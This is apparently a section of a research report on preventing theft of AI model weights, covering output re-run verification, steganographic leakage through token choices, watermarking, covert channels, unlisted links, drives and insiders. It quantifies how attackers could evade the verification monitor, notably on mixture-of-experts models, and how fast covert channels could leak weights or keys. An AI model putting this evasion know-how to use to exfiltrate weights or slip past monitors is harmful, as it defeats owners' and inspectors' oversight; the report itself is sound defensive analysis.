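An owner can leave far less room for hidden data by checking the random choices. A sampler calculates its random-looking numbers from a starting number called a seed. In one common method, it adds one of these numbers to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and find out which token an honest server would have sent, even when the choice looked free to the customer, as it did with Anna and Maria.

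Rinberg and colleagues turned this into a security system in a paper that they published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. It has three steps:

1. The server that handles customers' requests logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. An isolated verification server picks a secret random sample of the logged answers and re-runs them on a trusted copy of the model.
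3. The verification server flags tokens that an honest server would hardly ever have produced with that seed, and the security team investigates.

The checks take fairly little compute. The verifier reads the logged prompt and answer in a single pass and calculates what the next token should have been at every position, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating the answer again one token at a time. Because the verifier always continues from the text that the customer received, a difference at one position doesn't carry over to later ones.

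The verifier can check a small random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. For a service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2-kilobyte messages, 460 is about one in a million of the day's messages. To have a 99% chance of catching at least 100 messages with hidden data, the verifier has to check 12,460.

But honest runs don't always match. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding a second 4, but adding 4 + 4 first and then 1,000 gives 1,010. As with text compression, the rounding varies with the chip and with how it groups requests. The errors are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also change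 which parts of the model process a token, which makes the difference larger.

Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the texts, every run continued with the same token, and at nearly all the others, the runs continued with one of two tokens. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, the runs agreed at 99.8% of points. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from how busy, shared systems run a model. Outputs can still differ in a controlled test. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated runs on the same input did not match the first run.

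The verifier can't reject every mismatch, so it estimates how likely ordinary rounding errors were to produce the token the server sent. Karvonen, Reuter, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) developed this method in *DiFR*, where they use it to check whether a company that sells access to a model is running it correctly. They could reliably tell within 300 tokens that a provider had switched to a 4-bit version. The same check finds software faults, which might be reason enough for an owner to install the system.

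### The limit on hidden data

Suppose the verifier rejects any answer whose average surprise, given the seed, is above τ bits per token. An honest server would then produce each accepted answer of ℓ tokens with a probability of at least 2^(−ℓτ). These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at most 2^(ℓτ) different answers of that length can pass.

Theorem 5.1 in the paper by Rinberg and colleagues uses this count to limit what an attacker can send. If the attacker tries to send a random string of n bits, then

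chance that the recipient recovers it − 2^(−n) ≤ (2^(ℓτ) − 1) / 2^n

where 2^(−n) is the chance of guessing the string with no message at all. This is the byte-count rule again, with ℓτ usable bits in place of all the bits in the answer. It holds for any method of hiding data, even if the recipient knows the seed.

The theorem also gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate, V^ℓ × 2^(−ℓτ), where V is the number of tokens the model can choose from. This limit is of little practical use because it drops below 1 only if τ is more than log2(V), or about 16 bits per token, and at that setting the check blocks nothing. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be measured.

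To get those measurements, Rinberg and colleagues ran 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations through four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position and assumed that an attacker could make full use of the choice, but they didn't build an attack. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, less than 0.5% of the information in the output was usable, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. The estimate of more than 200 days for a 1 TB model comes from this result.

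The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result: "< 10^−2" (1%) in the abstract and 10^−2% (0.01%) in the body. The lower figure is almost certainly right. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) applied a version of the check to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Of many random sets of 250 answers, 98.4% contained at least one false alarm. That is consistent with about 4 answers per set having a false alarm, or roughly one false alarm per 13,000 tokens. At a rate of 1%, each set would have had about 500 false alarms, and most answers would have contained one. The model and perhaps the settings differ from those behind the main result, so this supports the lower figure but doesn't prove it.

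The 200-fold slowdown is relative to an attacker who uses all 16 bits of every token and therefore sends obvious nonsense. It leaves half a percent of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token. An attacker who already had to write natural text at 1.4 bits per token would be slowed down only about 18 times.

The calculation also leaves out compression. Compressing the 1 TB model 16x, to 62.5 GB, would cut the 200 days to 12.5. Google's APIs have an estimated volume of 9.2 TB a day. At 0.5% of that volume, or 46 GB a day, the compressed copy could leave in about 33 hours. These times assume that the attacker's accomplices receive every answer. The outsider with 200,000 accounts and ten pages of text a day would need about 23 years instead of 188 days if limited to 0.08 bits per token.

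Re-running answers could also help an inspector who counts bytes. A facility that sends out 400 GB of text every 30 days passes 62.5 GB in less than five days. If only 0.5% of that text could have carried weights, the most that could be hidden grows by 2 GB a month and takes about 31 months to reach 62.5 GB. That estimate is only as reliable as the checks behind the 0.5% figure. Compressing the text as well wouldn't extend the time, because compression removes the same unused capacity and leaves the 2 GB unchanged.

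The tests cover only text that a model generates in the standard way, one token at a time. Many companies speed this up by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to approve. Some versions accept any drafted token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more tokens to choose from. Longer prompts, up to 12,000 tokens, made the check only slightly less effective.

### Patient attackers and false alarms

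Even with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a service that produces 500 billion tokens a day (1 TB at two bytes each) would flag 50 million legitimate tokens daily. A single flag is therefore weak evidence, and an attacker who changes only a few tokens per answer can hide among the false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how to combine the flags.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues worked out one way to do it. They first measure how often honest answers contain a mismatch that rounding would not easily explain, meaning one where the right token was well ahead of its nearest rival. They then keep a running score that starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

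new score = old score × (1 + λ(A − q))

A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ, which is set using only earlier answers, controls how strongly the score reacts. If the server is honest, the expected score doesn't grow, and the probability that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in measuring q doubles this bound to 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The actual system averages seven such scores, each with its own definition of "well ahead".

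Detection depended heavily on whether the attacker knew the seed. When the attacker didn't know it, the running score raised an alarm in every test, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knows the seed can confine the hidden data to places where honest runs also differ. The table gives the results for such an attacker at the highest rate of hidden data tested.

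| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.030 | 0% |

The attacks got through only on the two mixture-of-experts models, whose honest answers also varied the most. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that four models are too few to show that the design was the cause, since the models also differ in other ways. Checking more than 250 answers would help only if the attack raised the mismatch rate above that of honest answers.

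The earlier check by Rinberg and colleagues did poorly in the same experiment. It raised alarms on every set of honest answers and on none of the attacks by someone without the seed. This was partly because Ortega-Fernandez and her co-authors counted only "dangerous" tokens and raised the alarm at the first one. The attacker's tokens fell into the original check's middle category, "suspicious", which covers unlikely tokens that were still among the model's top choices. A security team that also tracked the number of suspicious tokens would probably have noticed the attack.

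The next table compares the limits for a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day, assuming the attacker receives all of it.

| What the attacker can use | Bits per token | 1 TB copy | 62.5 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with no check on content | 16 | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| 5 bits per word, as Brown and colleagues assume | 3.8 | 4.3 days | 6.4 hours |
| Only the normal randomness of chatbot text | 1.4 | 11 days | 17 hours |
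| What the re-run check accepts | 0.08 | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| The undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.03 | 530 days | 33 days |

Owners can try to reduce the figures in the lower rows further. Rinberg and colleagues suggest settling near-ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order, so that honest servers vary less. They also calculate a lower limit for when the recipient doesn't know the seed, roughly 0.02 bits per token if about 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one. Protecting the seeds requires extra equipment, and they concede that an attacker might find prompts with more near-ties than usual.

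An encryption key could still get past any of these checks. Hiding a 32-byte key at 0.03 bits per token would take about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

### What the check takes for granted

All these limits depend on conditions that Rinberg and colleagues set out. Data must have no other way out, such as the timing of replies. The log must contain every answer exactly as it was sent, and nobody may alter the log afterwards. The verification server must be trustworthy and must not become a new route for theft, which the owner can prevent by letting it send out little more than a pass or fail. The attacker and any accomplices must not know in advance which answers the verifier will check. The owner should also block any outgoing message that doesn't answer a customer's request.

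The paper is inconsistent about seeds. Its threat model allows outside attackers to choose them, but a later appendix requires that no attacker can choose or influence them. The stricter requirement is safer to follow, because an attacker who can try seeds until an honestly generated answer happens to encode the right information can send that information without causing any mismatch.

An owner worried about thieves can meet most of these conditions. They can put a separate team in charge of the verifier, run several verifiers on different hardware, and generate the seeds on a machine the inference servers can't control. If the attacker may already have changed the current software, the verifier can use a version from before the break-in. The method of Ortega-Fernandez and her co-authors also needs a period when the owner knows the server hasn't been compromised, because it would treat an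 attack already under way as normal.

When the owner is the suspect, nearly all of these conditions fail. The owner writes the log, runs the verifier, knows or chooses the sample, generates the seeds and supplies the "honest" answers for comparison. It could also change the model so that revealing its own weights is intended behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues note that their system offers no protection in that case, since the re-run would match perfectly. The theorem still holds, but nobody outside the company could confirm that it applied.

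To use the check against a suspected owner, an inspector would need a verifier that the owner doesn't control, seeds that the owner didn't pick and a log from the inspector's own network tap. The verifier would also need the weights, so it would have to stay inside the facility, behind its own egress limit.

A cryptographic proof could let an inspector check a model's answers without receiving its weights. The owner commits to a fixed version of the model and later produces a short file showing that a given answer came from it. *Seal, Then Sample* reports such a proof for Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. An ordinary processor checked the proof in 46 seconds, but producing the answer and the proof took 13.9 hours. At that speed, 460 sampled answers would take one machine about nine months. To help rule out weights hidden in answers, the proof would also have to cover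 the random choice of each token, and the inspector would still need to know that the committed model wasn't designed to leak.

### Changing and marking the weights

Two other defences work on the weights themselves. One makes it harder to piece together weights stolen a little at a time, and the other helps identify a stolen copy.

The first is the regular rearrangement that the Redwood Research proposal suggested, an idea that Buck Shlegeris described in 2023. Parts of a language model multiply two tables of weights, A and B, and use only the product. The owner can pick a third table, O, that has an inverse, and change both:

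A × B = (A × O^(−1)) × (O × B)

The two new tables look nothing like the old ones, but the product is identical.

This defense is weak because the product never changes, which gives an attacker something stable to work from. Brown and colleagues needed only tens of training steps to recover the one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B they tested. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which made the attacker's reconstruction nearly 50% less accurate and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, but they expected a capable attacker to filter out the noise. An owner can use the defense as an extra obstacle but shouldn't subtract old traffic from the byte count because of it.

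The second defence is a forensic watermark. The owner makes tiny changes to selected weights that together encode a short message, such as the time and the data centre where that copy was running. If a stolen copy turns up, the owner can read the message to learn where and when the theft happened, but the watermark doesn't slow the theft down.

Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit message in one layer in a tenth of a second on a single chip. They then trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, as a thief might to adapt it. Fewer than 3% of the stored bits changed, and the error-correcting code recovered the whole message. The code adds 64 check bits to every 447 bits of data and can repair about seven errors in the resulting 511 bits, or 1.4%. The share of bits that changed must therefore have been well below 3%.

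The researchers consider watermarking the most promising of their defences because it is cheap and reasonably robust, but the evidence for its robustness is thin. They didn't test whether someone could remove the mark on purpose, or whether it survives their own compression method, which discards most of the fine detail in the weights. Restoring their small compressed model took 1 billion tokens of training, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. A thief who followed the paper's scenario might therefore erase the mark unintentionally.

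Reading the mark also requires the stolen weights, so the owner may never be able to check a copy that a thief runs in private. A dishonest owner can leave the mark out of the copy it sends away. An inspector could insist on adding a secret mark before the model goes into use, which might later tie a discovered copy to one facility. But if no marked copy turns up, the inspector can't tell whether none exists or one is well hidden.

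## How much could leave through channels that no meter watches?

The byte count covers only metered connections, and data can bypass the meters in two ways. One is to signal through something that wasn't built to carry data, such as the timing of packets or the flicker of a status light. These channels are usually slow. The other is to use an ordinary link that is missing from the owner's list of connections, such as a second fibre, a radio transmitter or the separate network that technicians use to repair servers. A link like that can be as fast as the metered one.

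### Covert channels

Engineers call the slow kind covert channels, a term from the days when many customers shared one computer. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to its author. The program could obviously leak data by writing it to a file that the author could read later. Less obviously, it could encode a few bits in the bill, because its author had to receive a copy. It could also switch between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while a second program on the same computer measured the slowdown. Lampson used "covert" for channels such as the slowdown, which are "not intended for information transfer at all".

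He thought that blocking every covert channel might cost too much. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he suggested the cheaper alternative of limiting how much the channels could carry.

The US Defense Department gave bandwidth thresholds for covert channels in its 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, classes bandwidths above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It treats less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings, and recommends keeping an audit record, where possible, for any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

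These thresholds suit documents. At 100 bits per second, a page of 3,000 characters leaks in four minutes. At the same rate, a 1 TB copy of a model would take about 2,500 years to leak, and a copy compressed 16x, to 62.5 GB, about 158 years.

### How much a channel can carry

The capacity of a channel depends on how often the sender can signal and how many different signals the receiver can tell apart. Without noise,

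capacity = signals per second × log2(number of distinguishable signals)

Suppose a server sends 100 packets a second and can release each one at any of eight moments. The timing of each packet then carries 3 bits, because 2^3 = 8, and the channel carries 300 bits per second. If delays elsewhere in the network blur the timing so much that the receiver can only distinguish early from late, the capacity drops to 100 bits per second.

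If the receiver also mistakes early for late, or the reverse, in a fraction e of cases, the capacity becomes

signals per second × (1 + e × log2(e) + (1 − e) × log2(1 − e))

With 10% errors, the channel still carries 53 bits per second, and with 40% it carries about 3. The capacity reaches zero only at 50%, when the receiver can do no better than guess. Lampson likewise warned that a program could send data reliably however small its effect on the system, provided the effect wasn't zero. But the sender has to add error-correcting bits, and *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* notes that sending even one bit may take considerable processing.

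A timing channel can carry more data when the link carries more packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives 100 Gbit/s as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre, and estimates that equipment there would handle millions of packets a second. If a million packets a second each carried one bit in their timing, 1 TB would take 93 days to leave, compared with 80 seconds if it were sent openly over the same link.

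Packet timing can carry only a limited amount of data beyond what the meter counts. If packets leave about once a second on average and the receiver can time them to a billionth of a second, timing carries at most about 31 bits per packet. The smallest standard Ethernet packet contains 512 bits, so timing adds at most 6% to the metered total. Busier links have shorter gaps between packets, so each gap can carry less hidden data. An inspector who adds 10% to the total therefore allows for timing, as long as the meter counts whole packets. This supports Greenblatt's view, in the Redwood Research proposal, that an owner could probably keep such channels negligible compared with the permitted traffic. He added that the owner might also have to keep attackers out of the computers that operate the cable.

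Timing is a bigger problem for an owner who relies on checking the content of answers. The check that re-runs the model left an attacker about 0.08 usable bits per token. Chat services often send each token in its own message, and hiding one bit in the timing of each message would leak more than 12 times as much. If the attacker's accomplices receive every answer from a service that writes 500 billion tokens a day, they would collect 62.5 GB in a day, which is the size of the compressed copy.

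### Light, radio, sound, power and heat

Computers also give off light, radio waves, sound and heat, and they draw more power when they work harder. Hostile software can turn any of these into a signal. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) collects measurements from experiments on computers with no connection to outside networks. The table gives a fast example of each type from the survey, with the time a single channel would need.

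| Source of the signal | Rate | Range | 1 TB copy | 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light from a disk-activity lamp | 4,000 bit/s | Line of sight | 63 years | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Radio waves from a graphics card | 400 bit/s | 1–7 m | 630 years | 0.6 seconds |
| Sound from a power supply | 50 bit/s | Up to 5 m | 5,100 years | 5 seconds |
| Magnetic field of a processor | 43 bit/s | Up to 1.5 m | 5,900 years | 6 seconds |
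| Current in the power line | 10 bit/s | Length of the line | 25,000 years | 26 seconds |
| Heat | 8 bits an hour | 40 cm | 114 million years | 32 hours |

The rate for the disk lamp requires an optical sensor, and it falls to 120 bits per second with a phone camera. Light can also travel the furthest, and Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, mentions reception by drone cameras at tens or hundreds of metres. But the camera needs a clear view, and *Covert Channel Communication as an Emerging Security Threat in 2.5D/3D Integrated Systems* considers it very unlikely that an unnoticed hostile camera would have a secure computer in view.

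None of these rates is an upper limit. Researchers are still finding new channels, and *SPECTER* (2026) describes one that controls the power to USB devices. A channel ten times as fast as the disk lamp would still need six years to send 1 TB, but it could send a 62.5 GB copy in under five months. However, Park and colleagues assume that hostile software is already on the computer and that nothing interferes with the signal. They note that real transfers are often considerably slower than the published rates.

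The short ranges matter as much as the low rates. Most of these signals fade within a few metres, so the receiver has to be inside the building, and the data still has to get out from there. In a data centre, such channels mainly serve to move data from a well-protected machine to a less protected one nearby. If the second machine has only metered connections to the outside, the byte count still includes anything it sends out.

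*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes tampered AI hardware that gradually leaks a model's weights by hiding them in the device's normal wireless transmissions. This method would not work on a server without wireless equipment.

### Ten thousand machines at once

Many machines in a large facility could leak at the same time. If 10,000 machines each send a different part of the weights at 100 bits per second, their combined rate is 1 Mbit/s. At that rate, a 1 TB copy leaves in 93 days and a 62.5 GB copy in 5.8 days.

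The rates add up like this only if the receiver can tell the 10,000 signals apart. One camera with a view of thousands of lamps could do it, but the racks in a data centre stand in rows and block one another from view. With sound or heat, someone would need a receiver close to almost every machine and a way to get the data from all those receivers out of the building.

When many machines send signals through the same medium, they compete for its capacity. For a channel with random background noise, the standard formula is

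capacity = B × log2(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. If B is 100 Hz and the signal is as strong as the noise, one machine can send 100 bits per second. Ten thousand machines sending independent signals in the same band make the total signal 10,000 times as strong, but the combined capacity rises to only about 1,330 bits per second. A 1 TB copy would then take about 190 years instead of 93 days. Machines on separate frequencies would interfere less, if the medium has enough usable frequencies.

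Power and timing channels have the same kind of bottleneck. Someone who measures the building's main electricity supply sees the total consumption of all the machines, and the other machines' ordinary workloads act as noise. A timing channel's capacity depends on how many packets use the outgoing cable, regardless of how many servers are behind it.

The 93-day figure is therefore a worst case for most of these channels. Light comes closest to it, since 250 disk activity lights in view of a suitable sensor, each sending 4,000 bits per second, would together reach the same 1 Mbit/s. An owner can prevent this cheaply by covering or disconnecting the lights.

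### Countermeasures and their costs

To block most other emissions, the owner has to change the building. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires shielding that stops radio signals from leaving the protected area, and equipment that conditions the power supply so that nobody can learn anything from the current outside that area. It also requires soundproofed walls and shielded racks for computers that process the weights, bans wireless devices, and generally prohibits windows.

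For one machine that sends 100 bits per second, the formula above gives a capacity of about one bit every two hours after shielding reduces the signal's power by a factor of a million. At that rate, a 32-byte key would take almost three weeks to leave. However, Park and colleagues report that low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal enclosures that block radio waves, though *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) notes that magnetic channels usually have limited rates.

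Shielding is hard to add later, which is one reason the draft standard covers it early. Every pipe, cable and air duct makes a hole in the enclosure, and an AI data centre needs a lot of power and cooling. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided how strong the rack shielding must be, or how to separate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

Timing channels need a different remedy. If every message has the same size and leaves at a fixed interval, neither its length nor its timing carries information. Customers then have to wait for the next slot, and the facility has to send dummy messages when it has no real ones, because an empty slot would also carry information.

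Dummy messages also add to the byte count. A facility that keeps a 10 Mbit/s link full sends 1 TB in 9.3 days, instead of the 75 days it takes at 400 GB a month, and the inspector can't assume the dummy messages are empty. The owner could put the meter before the device that adds them, but then someone has to make sure the device can't send data of its own.

A compromise is to keep the intervals fixed but let the rate change occasionally. If the facility chooses one of eight rates each hour, the choice reveals 3 bits an hour, or 72 bits a day. That is far too slow to leak model weights, but a key could still leave in under four days.

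*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway that re-times packets, so the servers don't control their timing, and rewrites parts of the packet headers that a sender could otherwise choose freely. The new values have to be unpredictable, or they would help outsiders hijack connections, so the owner and the inspector generate them jointly and neither can pick them. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They aim to add as little delay as possible, which matters to a service whose customers watch the answer appear.

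Researchers have long recognized that closing covert channels can hurt performance. Lampson mentioned slowing a program down or adding pointless disk activity as countermeasures, and lecture slides from Purdue University report that Lipner, writing in 1975, expected a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". NIST still warns, in a passage reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, that covert channels usually can't be completely eliminated without significantly affecting performance.

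NIST therefore asks organisations to measure the channels first. Its control SC-31, "Covert Channel Analysis", requires them to identify possible storage and timing channels and estimate the maximum bandwidth of each, according to CSF Tools' *SC-31*. Optional additions include testing which channels someone could really exploit and reducing their bandwidth to a chosen value. An inspector could add the results to the byte count:

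allowance = sum of the channels' maximum bandwidths × time

For example, 50 channels of 1 bit per second could leak at most about 200 MB in a year, or 0.3% of the 62.5 GB copy. This estimate is useful only if the analysis found every significant channel, and Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify them all, even in a moderately complex system.

NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems all leave out SC-31, covert channel analysis, so an owner can follow even the strictest set without doing it. The draft SL5 standard, which is only a partial list, doesn't add it either. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* reproduces NIST's advice that the analysis is worthwhile for systems that hold export-controlled information and connect to outside networks. The withdrawn US export rule of January 2025 would have put many facilities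 with closed frontier models in that category.

### Links missing from the list

A channel needs to carry about 16,000 bits per second, four times the rate of the disk lamp, to send out a compressed 62.5 GB copy within a year. A 1 TB copy would need about 250,000 bits per second. Few covert channels come near these rates, but almost any ordinary communication link exceeds the lower one. An old telephone modem, at 33,600 bits per second, could send the compressed copy in less than six months.

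A mobile connection with an upload speed of 50 Mbit/s can send 1 TB in under two days. If the inventory of links omits a second 100 Gbit/s fibre, the logs for the metered fibre can accurately show 400 GB a month while many copies of the weights leave through the other. Unlisted links are therefore the most serious threat to a claim that multi-terabyte weights never left.

An honest owner can easily forget some links, because a data centre has many connections besides the ones that serve customers. Technicians often use a separate management network to restart unresponsive servers, and it may have its own outside line in case the main network fails. The cooling, door locks, cameras and fire alarms may have connections that outside contractors installed. These systems normally send little data, but their network equipment may be able to carry far more. A firewall between them and the servers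 helps, although anyone who takes over the firewall can let traffic through.

One fibre cable usually contains many separate fibres, some of them unused, so a complete list of cables can still miss active fibres. A listed fibre can also carry a second signal in the light's phase or polarisation, properties that ordinary receivers may ignore because they read only brightness. The passive splitters in Greenblatt's design would pass that signal on, and a counter that reads only brightness would miss it. A gateway that receives every packet and retransmits it as new light removes the extra signal.

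Such a gateway protects only the fibres attached to it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* assumes physical monitoring of the building and does not try to solve the problem of secret communication devices. Greenblatt would make such devices harder to use by adding thick walls and a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves) to his single-entrance building. The draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices for a similar purpose, since staff have far less to search for when no radio is allowed.

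An owner worried about theft can rely on its own staff for these searches, because they want to find whatever is there. A dishonest owner does not need covert channels such as flickering lamps, because it can install a transmitter or a second fibre and leave it off the list. An inspector who suspects the owner should therefore spend far more effort looking for undeclared physical links than analysing covert channels, and can rule out those links only by searching the site.

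### Small secrets

Covert channels matter much more for encryption keys than for model weights. At 1 bit per second, a rate just above what the 1985 guideline accepts in most settings, a 32-byte key leaves in a little over four minutes. Even at 1 bit every ten seconds, it takes 43 minutes.

Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a compromised backup service and then needs only the key from the main development server to decrypt it. A covert channel could carry that key out, and a meter at the main site would show nothing unusual.

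The owner's best protection is to keep the key away from machines that an attacker might control. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to hold their keys in a separate secure component that the host computer can't read. Changing the key regularly gives only limited protection, because the old key still opens any backup copy that the attacker took before the change.

None of this helps an inspector who suspects the owner. A 32-byte key is 64 characters in hexadecimal, and an employee can read it out over the telephone. The inspector therefore has to know where every encrypted copy of the weights is and treat each one as usable.

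## Could someone carry a copy out on a drive?

Yes, and even an accurate egress log would not record it. At 1 gigabyte per second, a portable solid-state drive takes about 17 minutes to store a 1 TB copy of a model. If the carrier needs another ten minutes to reach the street, the copy leaves at an average of about 5 gigabits per second, nearly 40,000 times the two-year limit of 127 kilobits per second.

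The table gives round figures for commercially available devices. Many small drives slow down partway through a large file, so copying can take longer than the table shows.

| Device | Largest common capacity | Write speed | 1 TB copy | 62.5 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroSD memory card | 2 TB | 100 MB/s | 2.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| Portable hard disk | 5 TB | 130 MB/s | 2.1 hours | 8 minutes |
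| Portable solid-state drive | 8 TB | 1 GB/s | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| Data-centre solid-state drive | Over 100 TB | 3 GB/s | 6 minutes | 21 seconds |

The byte-count argument works because weights are large, but their size gives almost no protection against someone carrying them out on foot. A 1 TB memory card is the same size as a 64 GB one, about as big as a fingernail. An owner can slow a cable until a theft would take years, but can't similarly slow data carried out through a door. If 200 people left a building each day without being searched, each with a 1 TB card, they could carry out 200 TB a day, while a cable at the two-year limit would carry 1.4 GB.

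### From the stored weights to the street

An insider has to read the weights in usable form, write them to a device and get the device out of the building. The owner can put a control at each step, and most of these controls also produce a record that someone can check later.

| Step | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | Two-person approval, restricted software | Access and approval logs |
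| Writing them to a device | Blocked or missing ports, a ban on personal devices | Log of connected devices |
| Leaving the building | Searches, double doors, guards | Door records, camera footage |
| Removing a drive as equipment | Erasure or destruction on site | Inventory by serial number |

The first step offers the most protection. RAND pointed out that most work with a model doesn't require free access to the full weights, so a company can give staff an interface that makes copying difficult. The draft SL5 standard is stricter, allowing only tested and signed programs to run inside a weight enclave, where staff can't write and run their own code. It also emphasises two-person approval for operations involving the weights, and at least one of the two must be a custodian, the most heavily vetted kind of employee. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the cryptographic secret between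 the two people so neither can act alone.

If one employee in a hundred would help a thief and the company pairs people at random, both will be willing in only one pair in 10,000. But a thief doesn't recruit at random, and two colleagues who always work together may collude. For this control, NIST therefore recommends rotating the duty.

The draft also requires AI chips to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. Someone who pulled out a storage drive would then be unable to read the weights on it. Existing chips don't fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of the protection, and commercial security designs don't cover physical attacks. A technician with permission to open a server may therefore get around protections that would stop someone working remotely.

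At the second step, an owner can order machines without spare ports, block the ports physically or configure the operating system to refuse unfamiliar storage. An administrator can reverse that last setting, just as they can reverse a software bandwidth limit. Computers can also log each new device, but the log is useful only if a copy goes promptly to a server where the insider can't edit it. The ban has to include accessories that don't look like computers, such as a $180 USB cable that, according to RAND, can provide full remote control of a device.

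A phone could also carry a copy, since some phones hold 1 TB or more. The SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices keeps phones out of Red Zones, the hardened rooms that contain the protected network and every place where staff can use it.

The draft requires a mantrap at the exit, which is a small space between two interlocking doors that stops people from following a colleague through or sharing a badge. It doesn't require guards to search anyone who leaves. A later version may add searches, because this first one leaves many ordinary controls to existing standards. But searches are unpopular and slow. To find an object the size of a fingernail, guards would have to search every engineer, cleaner and contractor thoroughly at the end of every shift.

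The draft's alarm response time is 5 minutes for rooms where protected material lies open and 15 minutes where staff lock it away. At 1 GB/s, someone could write 300 GB in 5 minutes, so they could finish a 62.5 GB copy before a guard arrived, though the guard might still catch them holding it.

### Drives that leave for ordinary reasons

When storage drives fail, someone has to take them away. If a facility has 10,000 drives and 1% fail each year, about two leave every week for repair, replacement or destruction. A failed drive may still contain readable data, and its warranty may require the owner to return it to the manufacturer. The fast memory attached to AI chips loses its contents without power, so the risk comes mainly from the drives in servers and storage systems.

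Owners usually protect a drive by encrypting everything on it, so that destroying the key makes the data unreadable. Some also shred old drives on the premises. An inspector who suspects the owner can't rely on encryption, because the owner may have kept the key. The inspector would have more reason to trust shredding that their own staff had watched.

An inventory by serial number can show that a drive is missing, but not that someone copied a drive and put it back, and it doesn't cover unlisted devices. Counting the drives that come in as well as those that go out helps. If technicians bring in 100 new drives and take away 100 old ones, but the servers show only 98 replacements, then two of the outgoing drives came from somewhere else.

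Outside technicians are also a risk, and RAND lists vendors with access to information among the ways weights could get out. Under the SL5 draft, a custodian must escort vendors at all times in a Red Zone, and the company must log everything they do. The draft also calls for inspections of important hardware, but these are for detecting tampering and don't cover the data on a departing drive. The draft adds nothing to NIST's separate group of controls on storing, transporting and erasing storage media.

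Backup drives contain a full copy by design. RAND's list of risks includes extra copies with weaker security and physical access to devices at other locations. The SL5 draft leads to more such drives, because it requires large transfers between enclaves to go on encrypted media. It calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" in transit but doesn't specify any.

A useful transport record would include serial numbers, tamper-evident seals, the names of two couriers, and the times of departure and arrival. The times matter because if a van arrives 20 minutes late, someone could have used the delay to copy a 1 TB drive at 1 GB/s, and anyone with the decryption key could use the copy.

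### What insiders have taken

The best-documented insider theft at an AI developer was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centres. He took documents and sent them out over the network. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but doesn't mention model weights.

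Ding copied text and screenshots from internal pages into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The Wire China, which reported on the trial, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages. The government claimed 2,425 of them contained trade secrets. Even at 1 MB a page, the total would be about 14 GB, less than a quarter of the 62.5 GB copy. An egress limit low enough to protect weights might not have slowed him down.

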